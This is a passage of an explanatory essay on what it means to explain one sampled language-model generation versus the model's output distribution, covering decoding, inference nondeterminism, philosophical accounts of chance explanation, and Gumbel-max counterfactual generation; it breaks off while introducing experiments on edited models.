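# Explaining one sampled generation versus explaining a language model's output distribution

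## How sampled text is produced and what there is to explain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software called the decoder picks one, usually by a random draw. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. The complete text produced in response to a prompt is called a generation. Two generations from the same model and prompt may differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in the claims they contain.

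The question "why did the model write this?" can be about the probabilities the network computed, the particular text that came out, or the whole range of texts that could have come out. Researchers have different tools for each, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

### One step of generation

At each step, the model conditions only on the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. A single run of the network over the prefix, called a forward pass, produces one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

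Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, use a vocabulary of only four tokens. Each stands for something a customer-support agent might do next: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their invented logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

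pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider chooses. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first to 0.869, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.453. Temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

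Many decoders then remove the unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, the decoder adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable token, and stops as soon as the total reaches p. It discards the remaining tokens and rescales the probabilities of the ones it kept so that they sum to one. With p = 0.8, only the first two actions in the toy case remain, with probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24.

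The decoder then lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number from that interval, and selects the token whose segment contains it. Without any cut-off, the segment for escalating the case runs from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 makes the agent escalate even though looking up the order was three times as likely. The decoder appends the token to the prefix, and the next forward pass begins.

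The same weights and prefix give the same next-token probabilities, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. Chance enters only when the decoder picks a token, and the random numbers it uses are normally pseudo-random. An algorithm produces them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, starts both from the same seed, and checks that they sample identical text.

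The same token-by-token loop produces the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A standard network applies the same layers in the same order in every forward pass, and Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing it as trying out random lines of reasoning within one. The random token draws are enough to explain why two runs reason differently, though a provider may also have wrapped a search procedure around the model.

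### From single steps to whole texts

Because each token is drawn from probabilities that depend on all the earlier ones, the probability of a complete text is a product. For a prompt c and a text of n tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The last token is a special one that ends the text. Each factor is the probability after temperature and top-p are applied. The output distribution assigns a probability to every complete text that could follow the prompt. It depends on both the model and its sampling settings, so changing the temperature changes the distribution even though the model's weights stay the same.

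This distribution is too large to write down. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but there are still far too many plausible ones to list. Two simplifications make the distribution workable.

One approach is to ignore exact wording. An outcome map is a rule that sorts complete texts into outcomes, for instance by the final answer or by the kind of story told. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used a second language model to extract the final answer from each text. Adding up the probabilities of the texts with each outcome gives the outcome distribution, which may have only two or three entries.

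The other is to estimate the probability by resampling, which means cutting a generation at some point and letting the model continue from there many times. Each continuation is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that reach an outcome estimates its probability given that prefix. The estimate is noisy. If the true probability is 39 percent, an estimate from a hundred rollouts will typically be off by about five percentage points.

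### A running example

Bigelow and colleagues use the example of asking who the current British head of state is. The answer depends on the year, because Charles III succeeded Elizabeth II when she died in September 2022. Suppose a model first writes down the year and then answers. All the numbers that follow are invented, and for simplicity each year and each name counts as a single token.

The model writes 2024 with probability 0.6 and 2021 with probability 0.4. After 2024 it answers Charles with probability 0.95 and Elizabeth with 0.05. After 2021 it answers Charles with probability 0.10 and Elizabeth with 0.90. The product formula gives the probability of each of the four possible texts.

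| Year written | Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Charles | 0.6 × 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 2024 | Elizabeth | 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2021 | Charles | 0.4 × 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2021 | Elizabeth | 0.4 × 0.90 | 0.36 |

These four rows are the output distribution. If the outcome map depends only on the name, Charles has probability 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61 and Elizabeth has probability 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.39.

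The outcome distribution depends on the text generated so far. Before the model writes the year, the probabilities of the two outcomes are 0.61 and 0.39. They become 0.95 and 0.05 if it writes 2024, and 0.10 and 0.90 if it writes 2021. The year is a forking token, meaning that replacing it with another likely token greatly changes what follows.

Sampling settings also change these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of the two years are 0.69 and 0.31, and the overall probability of Charles rises to 0.69. With the temperature back at 1 and top-p at 0.85, the less likely name is excluded after either year. Only the choice of year is then random, so Charles has a probability of 0.60 and Elizabeth 0.40.

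### The three targets

Take a run that wrote 2021 and then answered Elizabeth. There are three things about it that one could set out to explain.

We can explain **the next-token probabilities at one step**, such as why the network put 0.90 on Elizabeth given the question and the year 2021, or why it split its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two years one step earlier. The explanation depends on the prefix and what the network does with it, not on the random draw at that step. Research on circuits aims to provide this kind of explanation. A circuit is a set of internal components that researchers claim carries out a computation in the forward pass. Each step has its own probabilities to explain, so a generation of a thousand tokens has a thousand such targets.

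Explaining the one text produced means explaining why this run produced 2021 and Elizabeth, although the model's output distribution favoured 2024 and Charles. The probabilities are not enough, because they were the same in the runs that produced 2024 and Charles. The explanation must also include the random draws. The first draw fell in the interval of length 0.4 for 2021. The second fell in the interval for Elizabeth, which had length 0.90 only because the first draw had selected 2021.

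An explanation can instead target the **output distribution**, or the coarser outcome distribution, for example by answering why 39 percent of generations name Elizabeth. The sampled run is then one observation among many, and a run that named Charles would call for the same explanation. In the example, the year accounts for nearly all of the figure, since 36 of the 39 percentage points come from generations that write 2021. If the model always wrote 2024 but was otherwise the same, it would name Elizabeth 5 percent of the time.

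It is easy to confuse one target of explanation with another. When the model wrote the year, it gave 2024 the higher probability, but the sampler drew 2021, and from then on the model was continuing a text in which the year was 2021. Someone who reads only the transcript may wrongly conclude that the model takes the year to be 2021. A model with these probabilities also produces the exact text of the Elizabeth run in 36 runs out of 100, so it would be a mistake to treat that run as a malfunction because the model answers Charles most of the time.

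In a reasoning model, the chain of thought up to a given sentence defines a distribution over everything that could come next. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to study these distributions rather than single rollouts. This is clearly right for finding out what a model tends to do. Single outputs still need explaining, because people who have to deal with the consequences of one particular output usually want to know about that output.

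### Whether temperature zero removes the problem

Greedy decoding removes the random draw by taking the most probable token at every step. Users select it by setting the temperature to zero, which software handles as a special case because the softmax formula would require dividing by zero. The output distribution then has all its weight on one text, so explaining the text is the same as explaining the distribution. In the example, the model writes 2024 and answers Charles every time.

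But the network still computes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the year. Greedy decoding ignores the 0.4 option, so it never shows a wrong answer that 39 percent of sampled runs would give. If the deployed model samples, a greedy transcript describes a different system from the one people use. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may bias an evaluation's estimate, or move the variance to where repeated sampling can't average it out. In this example, greedy decoding would give an estimate of zero for how often the model says Elizabeth.

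Users can't always set the temperature, either. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service rejects the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports, based on DeepSeek's documentation, that the company's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

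Even where temperature zero is available, repeating a prompt often produces different texts. The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Its researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

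The cause is that computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order varies because a server processes many users' requests together, and its low-level routines choose the order of addition according to how many requests there are. One user's result then depends on how many other requests the server is handling. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another common account, in which parallel threads on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same data, gives identical bits, and a forward pass usually contains no operations whose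 result depends on which thread finishes first.

The evidence since then favours the batch account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B over 32,640 next-token choices, first on one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Rerunning the single sequences changed nothing. Batching changed 62 of the greedy choices, and in all 62 the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Changing the chip or the software also causes differences, which *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) treats separately from batching.

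The effect is also erratic. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's output for one prompt diverged from the original at token 58 in a batch of 8, but matched it in batches of 32 and 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching made no difference at some sequence lengths, so a laboratory can see perfect repeatability by luck.

How much this matters depends mostly on the length of the text. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied batch size, numerical precision and chip for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and accuracy moved by around half a percent of its mean. Yuan and colleagues studied long chains of thought, where one changed token early on can affect thousands of later ones. They ran greedy decoding under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90 percent of one reasoning model's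 answers to a set of math problems diverged at some point. In the 32-bit format, only 2.2 percent did. The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups, though this sounds somewhat worse than it is because one problem is worth over 3 points. At one point where answers diverged, the tokens "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 percent under one setup, and 46.64 and 46.65 percent under another.

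Such noise would almost certainly not flip the year in the running example. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to logits about 0.41 apart, and that gap is larger than 99.9 percent of the shifts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured on their model, even in bfloat16. Greedy decoding would therefore output Charles on nearly any machine, and its output would not show the other 39 percent.

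Suppose instead that the probabilities for the year had been nearly tied, at 0.505 for 2024 and 0.495 for 2021, and that a change of batch swapped them. The greedy answer would change from Charles to Elizabeth, but under sampling the probability of Charles would fall only from 0.53 to 0.52. In a case like this, the greedy text is a less stable thing to explain than the outcome distribution, even though one would expect turning off the randomness to make it more stable.

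The probabilities at each step also vary slightly with numerical conditions. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured them directly in four models while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted appreciably, while those near 0 and 1 shifted much less. The prefix therefore determines the probabilities exactly only when the numerical conditions are also fixed.

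Engineers can remove these differences between runs by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such routines, all thousand of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts came out identical, but the server took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to making this standard. They distinguish identical bits on every run from a stable distribution of outputs and from a stable meaning. They argue that requiring identical bits hides important facts about a model, including rare dangerous answers that appear only under repeated sampling.

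They are right about greedy decoding but wrong to group it with exact arithmetic. Their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling, but the GPT-2 script shows that a sampler with a fixed seed can reproduce its output. A server with exact arithmetic, a temperature of 1 and a fixed seed could return the same Elizabeth answer every time, while other seeds would still produce Charles in 61 percent of runs.

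## What it means to explain an event that happened by chance

Philosophers of science have long argued about how to explain chance events. Their examples were radioactive atoms, infections and urns of coloured balls, but most of the arguments also apply to a random token draw. We can test them on two runs of the British monarch example. In both, the model writes 2024. It then answers Charles in the likely run, whose full text has probability 0.57, and Elizabeth in the unlikely run, whose full text has probability 0.03. The runs share the prompt, weights, settings and every word up to the name. For now, we assume the draws are truly random.

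### Does the event have to be probable?

Most later accounts are replies to Carl Hempel, who took an explanation to be an argument with the event as its conclusion. In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, Hempel (1968) contrasts two kinds of explanation. In a deductive-nomological explanation, laws and particular facts logically imply that the event occurred. In an inductive-statistical explanation, the laws are statistical, and the premises only make the event highly probable. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) repeats one of Hempel's examples. John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he received penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin.

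This rests on the principle that an answer to "why did X occur?" must show that X was to be expected, at least with reasonable certainty. It is a little unclear how probable X must be. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* puts Hempel's threshold at one half. By that standard, only the likely run has an explanation. If "reasonable certainty" means something like 95 percent, neither complete text has one.

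Hempel also required an explanation to place the event in the narrowest class that, as far as we know, makes a difference to its probability (the requirement of maximal specificity). Once we know that the model wrote 2024, we have to use the probabilities given that year, which are 0.95 for Charles and 0.05 for Elizabeth. So Hempel's account can explain the name in the likely run, given the year, even on the strict reading, but it can't explain the name in the unlikely run at all.

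Hempel's view that an explanation must show the event was highly probable is hard to accept for language models, because almost every complete text is improbable. If a model writes a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Peter Railton raised the same objection using a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel's account can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped at any particular place, although it had to stop somewhere.

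Richard Jeffrey replied in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (1969) that explaining a chance outcome means understanding the process, and that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. Sober retells a persuasive example from genetics. Two parents who each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B have a child with two copies of A. The chance of this was only 0.25, but the way genes pass from parents to children still explains it. On this view the two runs have the same explanation, which is that the network computed certain probabilities and the decoder drew from them. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that one could treat them as certain in any decision. For those, he accepted Hempel's kind of argument.

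Wesley Salmon also objected to Hempel's high-probability requirement, arguing that high probability isn't enough to explain an event. In his example, John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as almost everyone who takes it does. Citing the vitamin C gives an argument of the form Hempel wanted, but it doesn't explain the recovery, because colds clear up within a week anyway. It's easy to make the same mistake with a language model. Someone might say that the model answered Charles because the user wrote "please", and that 95 percent of runs with "please" and the year 2024 answer Charles. If the figure is also 95 percent without "please", the word doesn't explain the answer.

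Salmon's criterion is statistical relevance, meaning whether a fact changes the probability of the event. The year meets it, since writing 2024 raises the probability of Charles from 0.61 to 0.95 and lowers that of Elizabeth from 0.39 to 0.05. As a first approximation, Salmon said that an explanation raises the event's probability, which would let the year explain Charles but not Elizabeth. He later called the increase a by-product of something more fundamental, and Sober counts him with Jeffrey as an "egalitarian", who thinks that a theory can explain improbable outcomes as well as probable ones. The year then belongs in the account of both runs, even though it made Elizabeth, the answer in the unlikely run, less probable.

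### Deriving the chance and adding the outcome

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, gave the egalitarian view a definite structure. His example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during a very short interval. The probability of this is tiny, since such nuclei last billions of years on average. Physicists can derive from quantum theory a law that every such nucleus has probability 1 − exp(−λt) of decaying in an interval of length t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238. We can deduce from this law, and from the fact that the nucleus was uranium-238, that it had this probability of decaying. Railton then adds that the nucleus did decay, which he calls a parenthetic addendum.

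The argument's conclusion is a probability, so nothing requires the probability to be high. For the name in the unlikely run, the explanation goes as follows:

1. On a prefix that ends in 2024, the network gives Elizabeth a probability of 0.05, and the decoder selects each token with the probability it has been given.
2. This run had that prefix, so it had a probability of 0.05 of continuing with Elizabeth.
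3. It did continue with Elizabeth.

The likely run has the same explanation, with 0.95 and Charles in place of 0.05 and Elizabeth. Railton adds that the addendum lets us chain explanations, because the fact that something happened can be a premise in explaining what happened next. This suits text generation well, since the explanation of the year ends with "and it wrote 2024", and that fact about the prefix is a premise in the explanation of the name.

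He is also careful about which fact an explanation covers. Uranium-238 emits alpha particles at two energies, and the probability of a decay is the sum of the probabilities for each energy. That sum explains why a decay occurred, but not why a higher-energy decay occurred. The same distinction applies to outcome maps. The probability 0.39 helps explain why a run answered Elizabeth by any route, but an explanation of why a run wrote 2024 and then Elizabeth has to use the probability of that text, 0.03.

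Railton also wants an explanation to include the mechanism behind the law. Falling air pressure causes bad weather, but someone who knows only this doesn't know how it does so. A researcher who resamples a thousand times after 2024 and finds Elizabeth in about 5 percent of the rollouts is in a similar position. The researcher fully understands the decoder's part but still has to find out how the network arrived at 0.05.

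On Railton's account, the unlikely run has just as good an explanation as the likely one, but many people feel otherwise. According to Papineau's *Probabilities and Causes* (1985), the standard view is that a cause explains its effect better when it makes that effect more probable. Judging by the arithmetic, I think much of the feeling that the likely run is better explained comes from doubt about whether the explanation is true.

 

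Suppose that one request in a hundred goes to a faulty server that always returns 2024 and Elizabeth. Someone who sees the unlikely run should put the chance of a fault at about one in four, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.25. The likely run would rule out a fault. An improbable output is therefore a good reason to check whether the assumed probabilities were correct. If they were, the explanation is no worse for an improbable output than for a probable one.

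### Why this answer rather than the other one

David Lewis agreed that chance events have explanations, within limits. He argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. To answer a question with "rather than" in it, we need only say how the actual history differs from the one the alternative would have had. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne, because it would have been just as much a cause of his going to the other places.

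When an outcome is a matter of chance, it and its alternative would have the same history. Lewis concludes that we can explain why a chance event happened, but never why it happened rather than its alternative, whatever the probabilities were. In both test runs, the history of the name includes the question, the weights and the year 2024. We can cite all of these to explain Elizabeth in one run and Charles in the other, but they don't explain why either run produced its name rather than the other name, even for Charles, which had a probability of 0.95.

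The verdict changes if we compare the likely run with a run that wrote 2021 and then Elizabeth. The two runs already differ before the name, so "because it had written 2021" is a proper answer to why the second run named Elizabeth. On Lewis's view, there is then no answer to why it wrote 2021 rather than 2024.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of position an untenable compromise. If we can explain outcomes that weren't determined, he argues, we can also explain why they occurred rather than others. Sober quotes his test. A fact X is relevant to why E happened rather than A when

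P(E | X, B, E or A) ≠ P(E | B, E or A)

where B is the background information. In other words, assume that one of the two outcomes happened, and ask whether X changes the probability that it was E. Charles and Elizabeth are the only possible names in the example, so that assumption adds nothing. The year 2024 raises the probability of Charles, so it is relevant to why the likely run answered Charles rather than Elizabeth. It also lowers the probability of Elizabeth, and since any change counts, it is relevant to why the unlikely run answered Elizabeth rather than Charles.

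That second result is odd, because 2024 favoured Charles. Sober objects that the test treats E and A alike, when an explanation of why E happened rather than A must cite something that favours E. His rule requires the cited facts to cause E, to cause A's absence, and to make E more probable than A. By this rule, the year explains why the likely run produced Charles rather than Elizabeth, but not why the unlikely run produced Elizabeth rather than Charles.

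Under Sober's rule, the unlikely run has a worse explanation than the likely one. The likely run was the most probable of the four possible texts, so the model and prompt explain why it occurred rather than any of the other three. They don't explain why the unlikely run occurred rather than any of the others, because it was the least probable, but they do explain why it named Elizabeth rather than Victoria, a name this model never gives.

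Lewis and Sober disagree about the likely run, and whose view is more useful depends on why the question was asked. Someone surprised by a single answer may be satisfied to learn that the model gave it a high probability. But if two transcripts are identical until the name, a reader comparing them wants to know why the names differ, and Lewis is right that nothing in the prompt or the earlier text caused the difference.

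### Particular events and types of event

"Writing 2024 caused this answer" is a claim about one run, while "Writing 2024 causes the model to answer Charles" is a claim about a type of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls these token-causal and type-causal claims. "Token" there means a particular instance, not a language model's token, so "particular" is the safer word here.

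A causal claim that is true in general can be false of a particular case. Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if the second would have been much less probable without the first. In the likely run, the model wrote 2024 and then Charles, which had a probability of 0.95. If it had written 2021 instead, Charles would have had a probability of only 0.10, so the year was a cause of the answer. In the unlikely run, the model wrote Elizabeth after 2024, despite a probability of only 0.05. Elizabeth would have had a probability of 0.90 after 2021, so the year made that answer less likely and was not a cause of it. A reader who knows that the year generally affects the answer would therefore be wrong to cite it as the cause in the unlikely run.

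A cause doesn't have to make its effect likely. Philosophers often use the example of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated late syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not. On Sober's rule, it doesn't explain why Jones developed paresis rather than escaping it. Similarly, suppose a phrase in a prompt raises the probability of a dangerous answer from zero to 2 percent. The phrase causes dangerous answers in general, and it is a cause of each one that appears. It explains why a dangerous answer came from this prompt rather than from the version without the phrase, but not why this run was dangerous when 49 out of 50 runs with the phrase are harmless.

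Lewis extends his account to types of event by looking for what their causal histories have in common. A particular struck match lights through friction, heat and the release of oxygen, and so do struck matches in general. He also allows more modest generalizations. Meteorologists, for example, know what commonly happens in storms without having a law that covers every case. Most general claims about language models are similarly modest. They hold for a certain model and settings over some range of prompts, and one transcript can't establish them. Even the verdicts on the two particular runs relied on the probabilities after 2021, which neither transcript contains.

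### Whether a logged seed explains the output

So far the draws have counted as truly random, but they normally come from an algorithm. If the operator has logged the seed, one can argue that nothing happened by chance:

1. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers.
2. The weights and the prefix fix the next-token probabilities, as long as the numerical conditions are also the same.
3. Those probabilities, the decoder's settings and the next random number fix the token.
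4. The token fixes the next prefix, so the same holds at every later step.

Anyone with the seed, prompt, weights, settings and numerical conditions can reproduce the output. All of these are needed, so a log that holds only the seed is not enough.

The conclusion also affects the philosophical accounts. Railton restricts his model to indeterministic processes because "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". He reports that Hempel accepted the same restriction for statistical explanation. On Lewis's account, the two histories now differ. Suppose the random numbers were 0.31 and 0.97 in the unlikely run and 0.31 and 0.42 in the likely one, and the decoder assigns the segment from 0 to 0.95 to Charles and the rest to Elizabeth. The unlikely run answered Elizabeth rather than Charles because its second number was above 0.95. Sober's comparison also changes.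 A true deterministic theory gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 and so explains it against every alternative, which means the unlikely run no longer has a worse explanation than the likely one.

So the seed does explain something, but the explanation is almost useless for any other prompt. The number 0.97 has no connection with monarchs, and it led to Elizabeth only because the segment for Elizabeth came last. If the decoder had placed that segment first, from 0 to 0.05, the same number would have produced Charles. With a different question, 0.97 selects whatever token lies near the end of the interval. If a small change to the prompt makes the model begin with an extra word, that word uses up the first random number, and the decoder picks every later token with a different number than before.

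Logging more seeds doesn't help much. Sober imagines drawing a ball a thousand times from an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green, and getting 205 green and 795 red. A deterministic explanation might need a separate physical account of each draw, while the urn's composition covers all the draws at once. He counts both the detail of the first explanation and the unification of the second as virtues. A thousand logged seeds would likewise account for a thousand answers one by one, but leave out the fact that the name depends heavily on the year. A person can use that fact to change the answers. If a year in the question works as well as a year the model wrote itself, adding "it is 2024" to the prompt should remove most of the Elizabeth answers.

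A language model's probabilities help cause its answer, whether the random number comes from an algorithm or a decaying atom. The computer calculates them, and the decoder uses them to set the lengths of the segments. If the network had given Elizabeth 0.02 instead of 0.05, Charles's segment would have reached 0.98, and the draw of 0.97 would have produced Charles. Railton might reply that probabilities don't belong in the explanation of a deterministic process, but his objection is to probabilities that describe an outcome without helping to produce it, like the odds on a roulette wheel.

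## What this generation would have been under a change

A fixed-noise counterfactual is a claim about what one particular generation would have contained if something had been different and the random draws had been the same. People want such claims when they ask, for example, whether a different prompt would have prevented a particular harmful answer. An operator who has logged the run's seed can try to answer this by changing the prompt and running the model again from the same seed. However, two samplers with identical output distributions can give opposite answers.

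### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models. Suppose that adding "I'm reading an old newspaper" to the question about the head of state lowers the probability that the model writes 2024 from 0.6 to 0.4, but doesn't change how it picks a name once it has written the year.

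An **association** is a pattern in data that someone has only observed. In a log of past conversations, for example, answers might contain "2024" less often when the prompt mentions newspapers, perhaps only because people who mention newspapers ask about older events.

In an **intervention**, the operator changes something and looks at the results. For example, the operator adds the newspaper sentence, generates many new texts, and finds that 40 percent of them contain 2024.

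A **counterfactual** is about how a case that has already happened would have gone if something had been different. For example, one run produced 2024 without the newspaper sentence, and the counterfactual question is whether that same run would have produced 2024 with it.

Rerunning the model answers only the question about intervention. The new runs use new random draws, which don't depend on the draws in the original run. A thousand reruns would estimate the 0.4 more accurately, but they would still estimate 0.4 if the original run had written 2021. The same is true when researchers change the model's weights and sample again, or resample a chain of thought from some point onward.

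### Why the probabilities leave the answer open

We can think of each run as having two outcomes, the year it writes without the newspaper sentence and the year it would write with it. Let x be the share of runs that write 2024 either way. Given x, the known probabilities determine the other entries in the table.

| | 2024 with the sentence | 2021 with the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 without it | x | 0.6 − x | 0.6 |
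| 2021 without it | 0.4 − x | x | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.4. Our run is one of the 60 percent that wrote 2024 without the sentence, so the probability that it would still have written 2024 with it is x / 0.6, which can range from 0 to 2/3. In general, if a change moves a token's probability from p to q, the probability that a run with that token would have kept it lies between max(0, p + q − 1) / p and min(p, q) / p.

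Simple decoders reach both ends of the range. If a decoder always gives 2024 the first segment of the interval, adding the sentence shrinks that segment from 0 to 0.6 down to 0 to 0.4. A run that wrote 2024 would still write it if its draw was below 0.4, which has probability 2/3. If a decoder instead gives the first segment to the most probable token, the segment from 0 to 0.6 belongs to 2024 without the sentence and to 2021 with it, so every run that wrote 2024 would have written 2021. Both decoders write each year with exactly the right probability on both prompts, so ordinary sampling can't distinguish them, however many samples are drawn.

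Output probabilities alone therefore do not determine the counterfactual. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) gives an example in which a change makes the observed outcome more probable, yet the probability that this outcome would still have occurred can be anything from 0 to 1. That full range is possible only when the outcome's probabilities before and after the change add up to 1 or less. If a change moves a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.94, at least 93 percent of the runs that produced the token would still have produced it, whatever the sampler. Output probabilities constrain the counterfactual least at positions where no token was highly probable, which are often the ones people ask about.

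### Separating the noise from the model

To get a single answer, we have to specify how the sampler works. A structural causal model does this by writing each variable as a fixed function of other variables and some independent noise. Two groups built such models for text generation at about the same time: Ravfogel's, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Both used the Gumbel-max construction. At each step, the sampler draws a separate noise value gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit zᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

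next token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + gᵢ)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This distribution makes the construction reproduce softmax exactly. If token i has the total x, each rival j falls below it with probability exp(−exp(zⱼ − x)). Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals and averaging over x gives

P(i wins) = ∫ exp(zᵢ − x) · exp(−e⁻ˣ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) dx = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

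which is the softmax formula at temperature 1. Once we know the noise, the whole text follows from the model and the prompt.

Chatzi and colleagues record the state of the random number generator at each step of the original run and use it to regenerate the same noise later. This works only if the decoder used Gumbel-max sampling and someone kept the record. Ravfogel and colleagues need only the text, because they infer noise that could have produced it:

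1. Run the original model over the text to get the logits at each position.
2. At each position, draw a winning total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The same distribution works whichever token won, because, as *TACC* (2026) states in its account of noise inference for other discrete outcomes, the size of the highest total is independent of which option has it.
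3. Draw a total for every other token from its own shifted Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winning total.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals, which leaves the noise.
5. Generate a text with the changed model or prompt, using this noise position by position. Beyond the end of the original text, draw new noise.

In the example, the logits are the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4, about −0.51 and −0.92. Suppose the inferred totals are 0.80 for 2024 and −0.20 for 2021, a lead of 1.00 for 2024. The noise values are then 1.31 and 0.72. With the newspaper sentence, the two logits swap and the totals become 0.39 for 2024 and 0.21 for 2021, so the run still produces 2024. The sentence reduces 2024's lead by 0.81, so a run with an original lead of only 0.50 would have switched to 2021.

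The transcript doesn't contain the lead, so we have to repeat the inference many times. The lead exceeds 0.81 in two thirds of the repetitions, so Gumbel-max sampling gives a probability of 2/3, the top of the possible range, compared with 0.4 for a fresh run.

Suppose the run wrote 2024 and then answered Charles. If it keeps 2024 under the change, the name's probabilities are the same as before, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that replayed noise then returns the observed outcome with probability 1. If it switches to 2021, the probability of Charles falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the run keeps Charles with probability 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. This run would therefore still have answered Charles with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.11 ≈ 0.70, compared with 0.44 for a fresh run with the newspaper sentence.

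### Replaying noise through edited models

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to check whether common ways of editing a model change only what they are supposed to change. They worked with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. One method, MEMIT, rewrites a stored fact by changing a few of the weights. The researchers used it to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activations, once to make answers more truthful and once to make text about men resemble text about women. Finally, they tested instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

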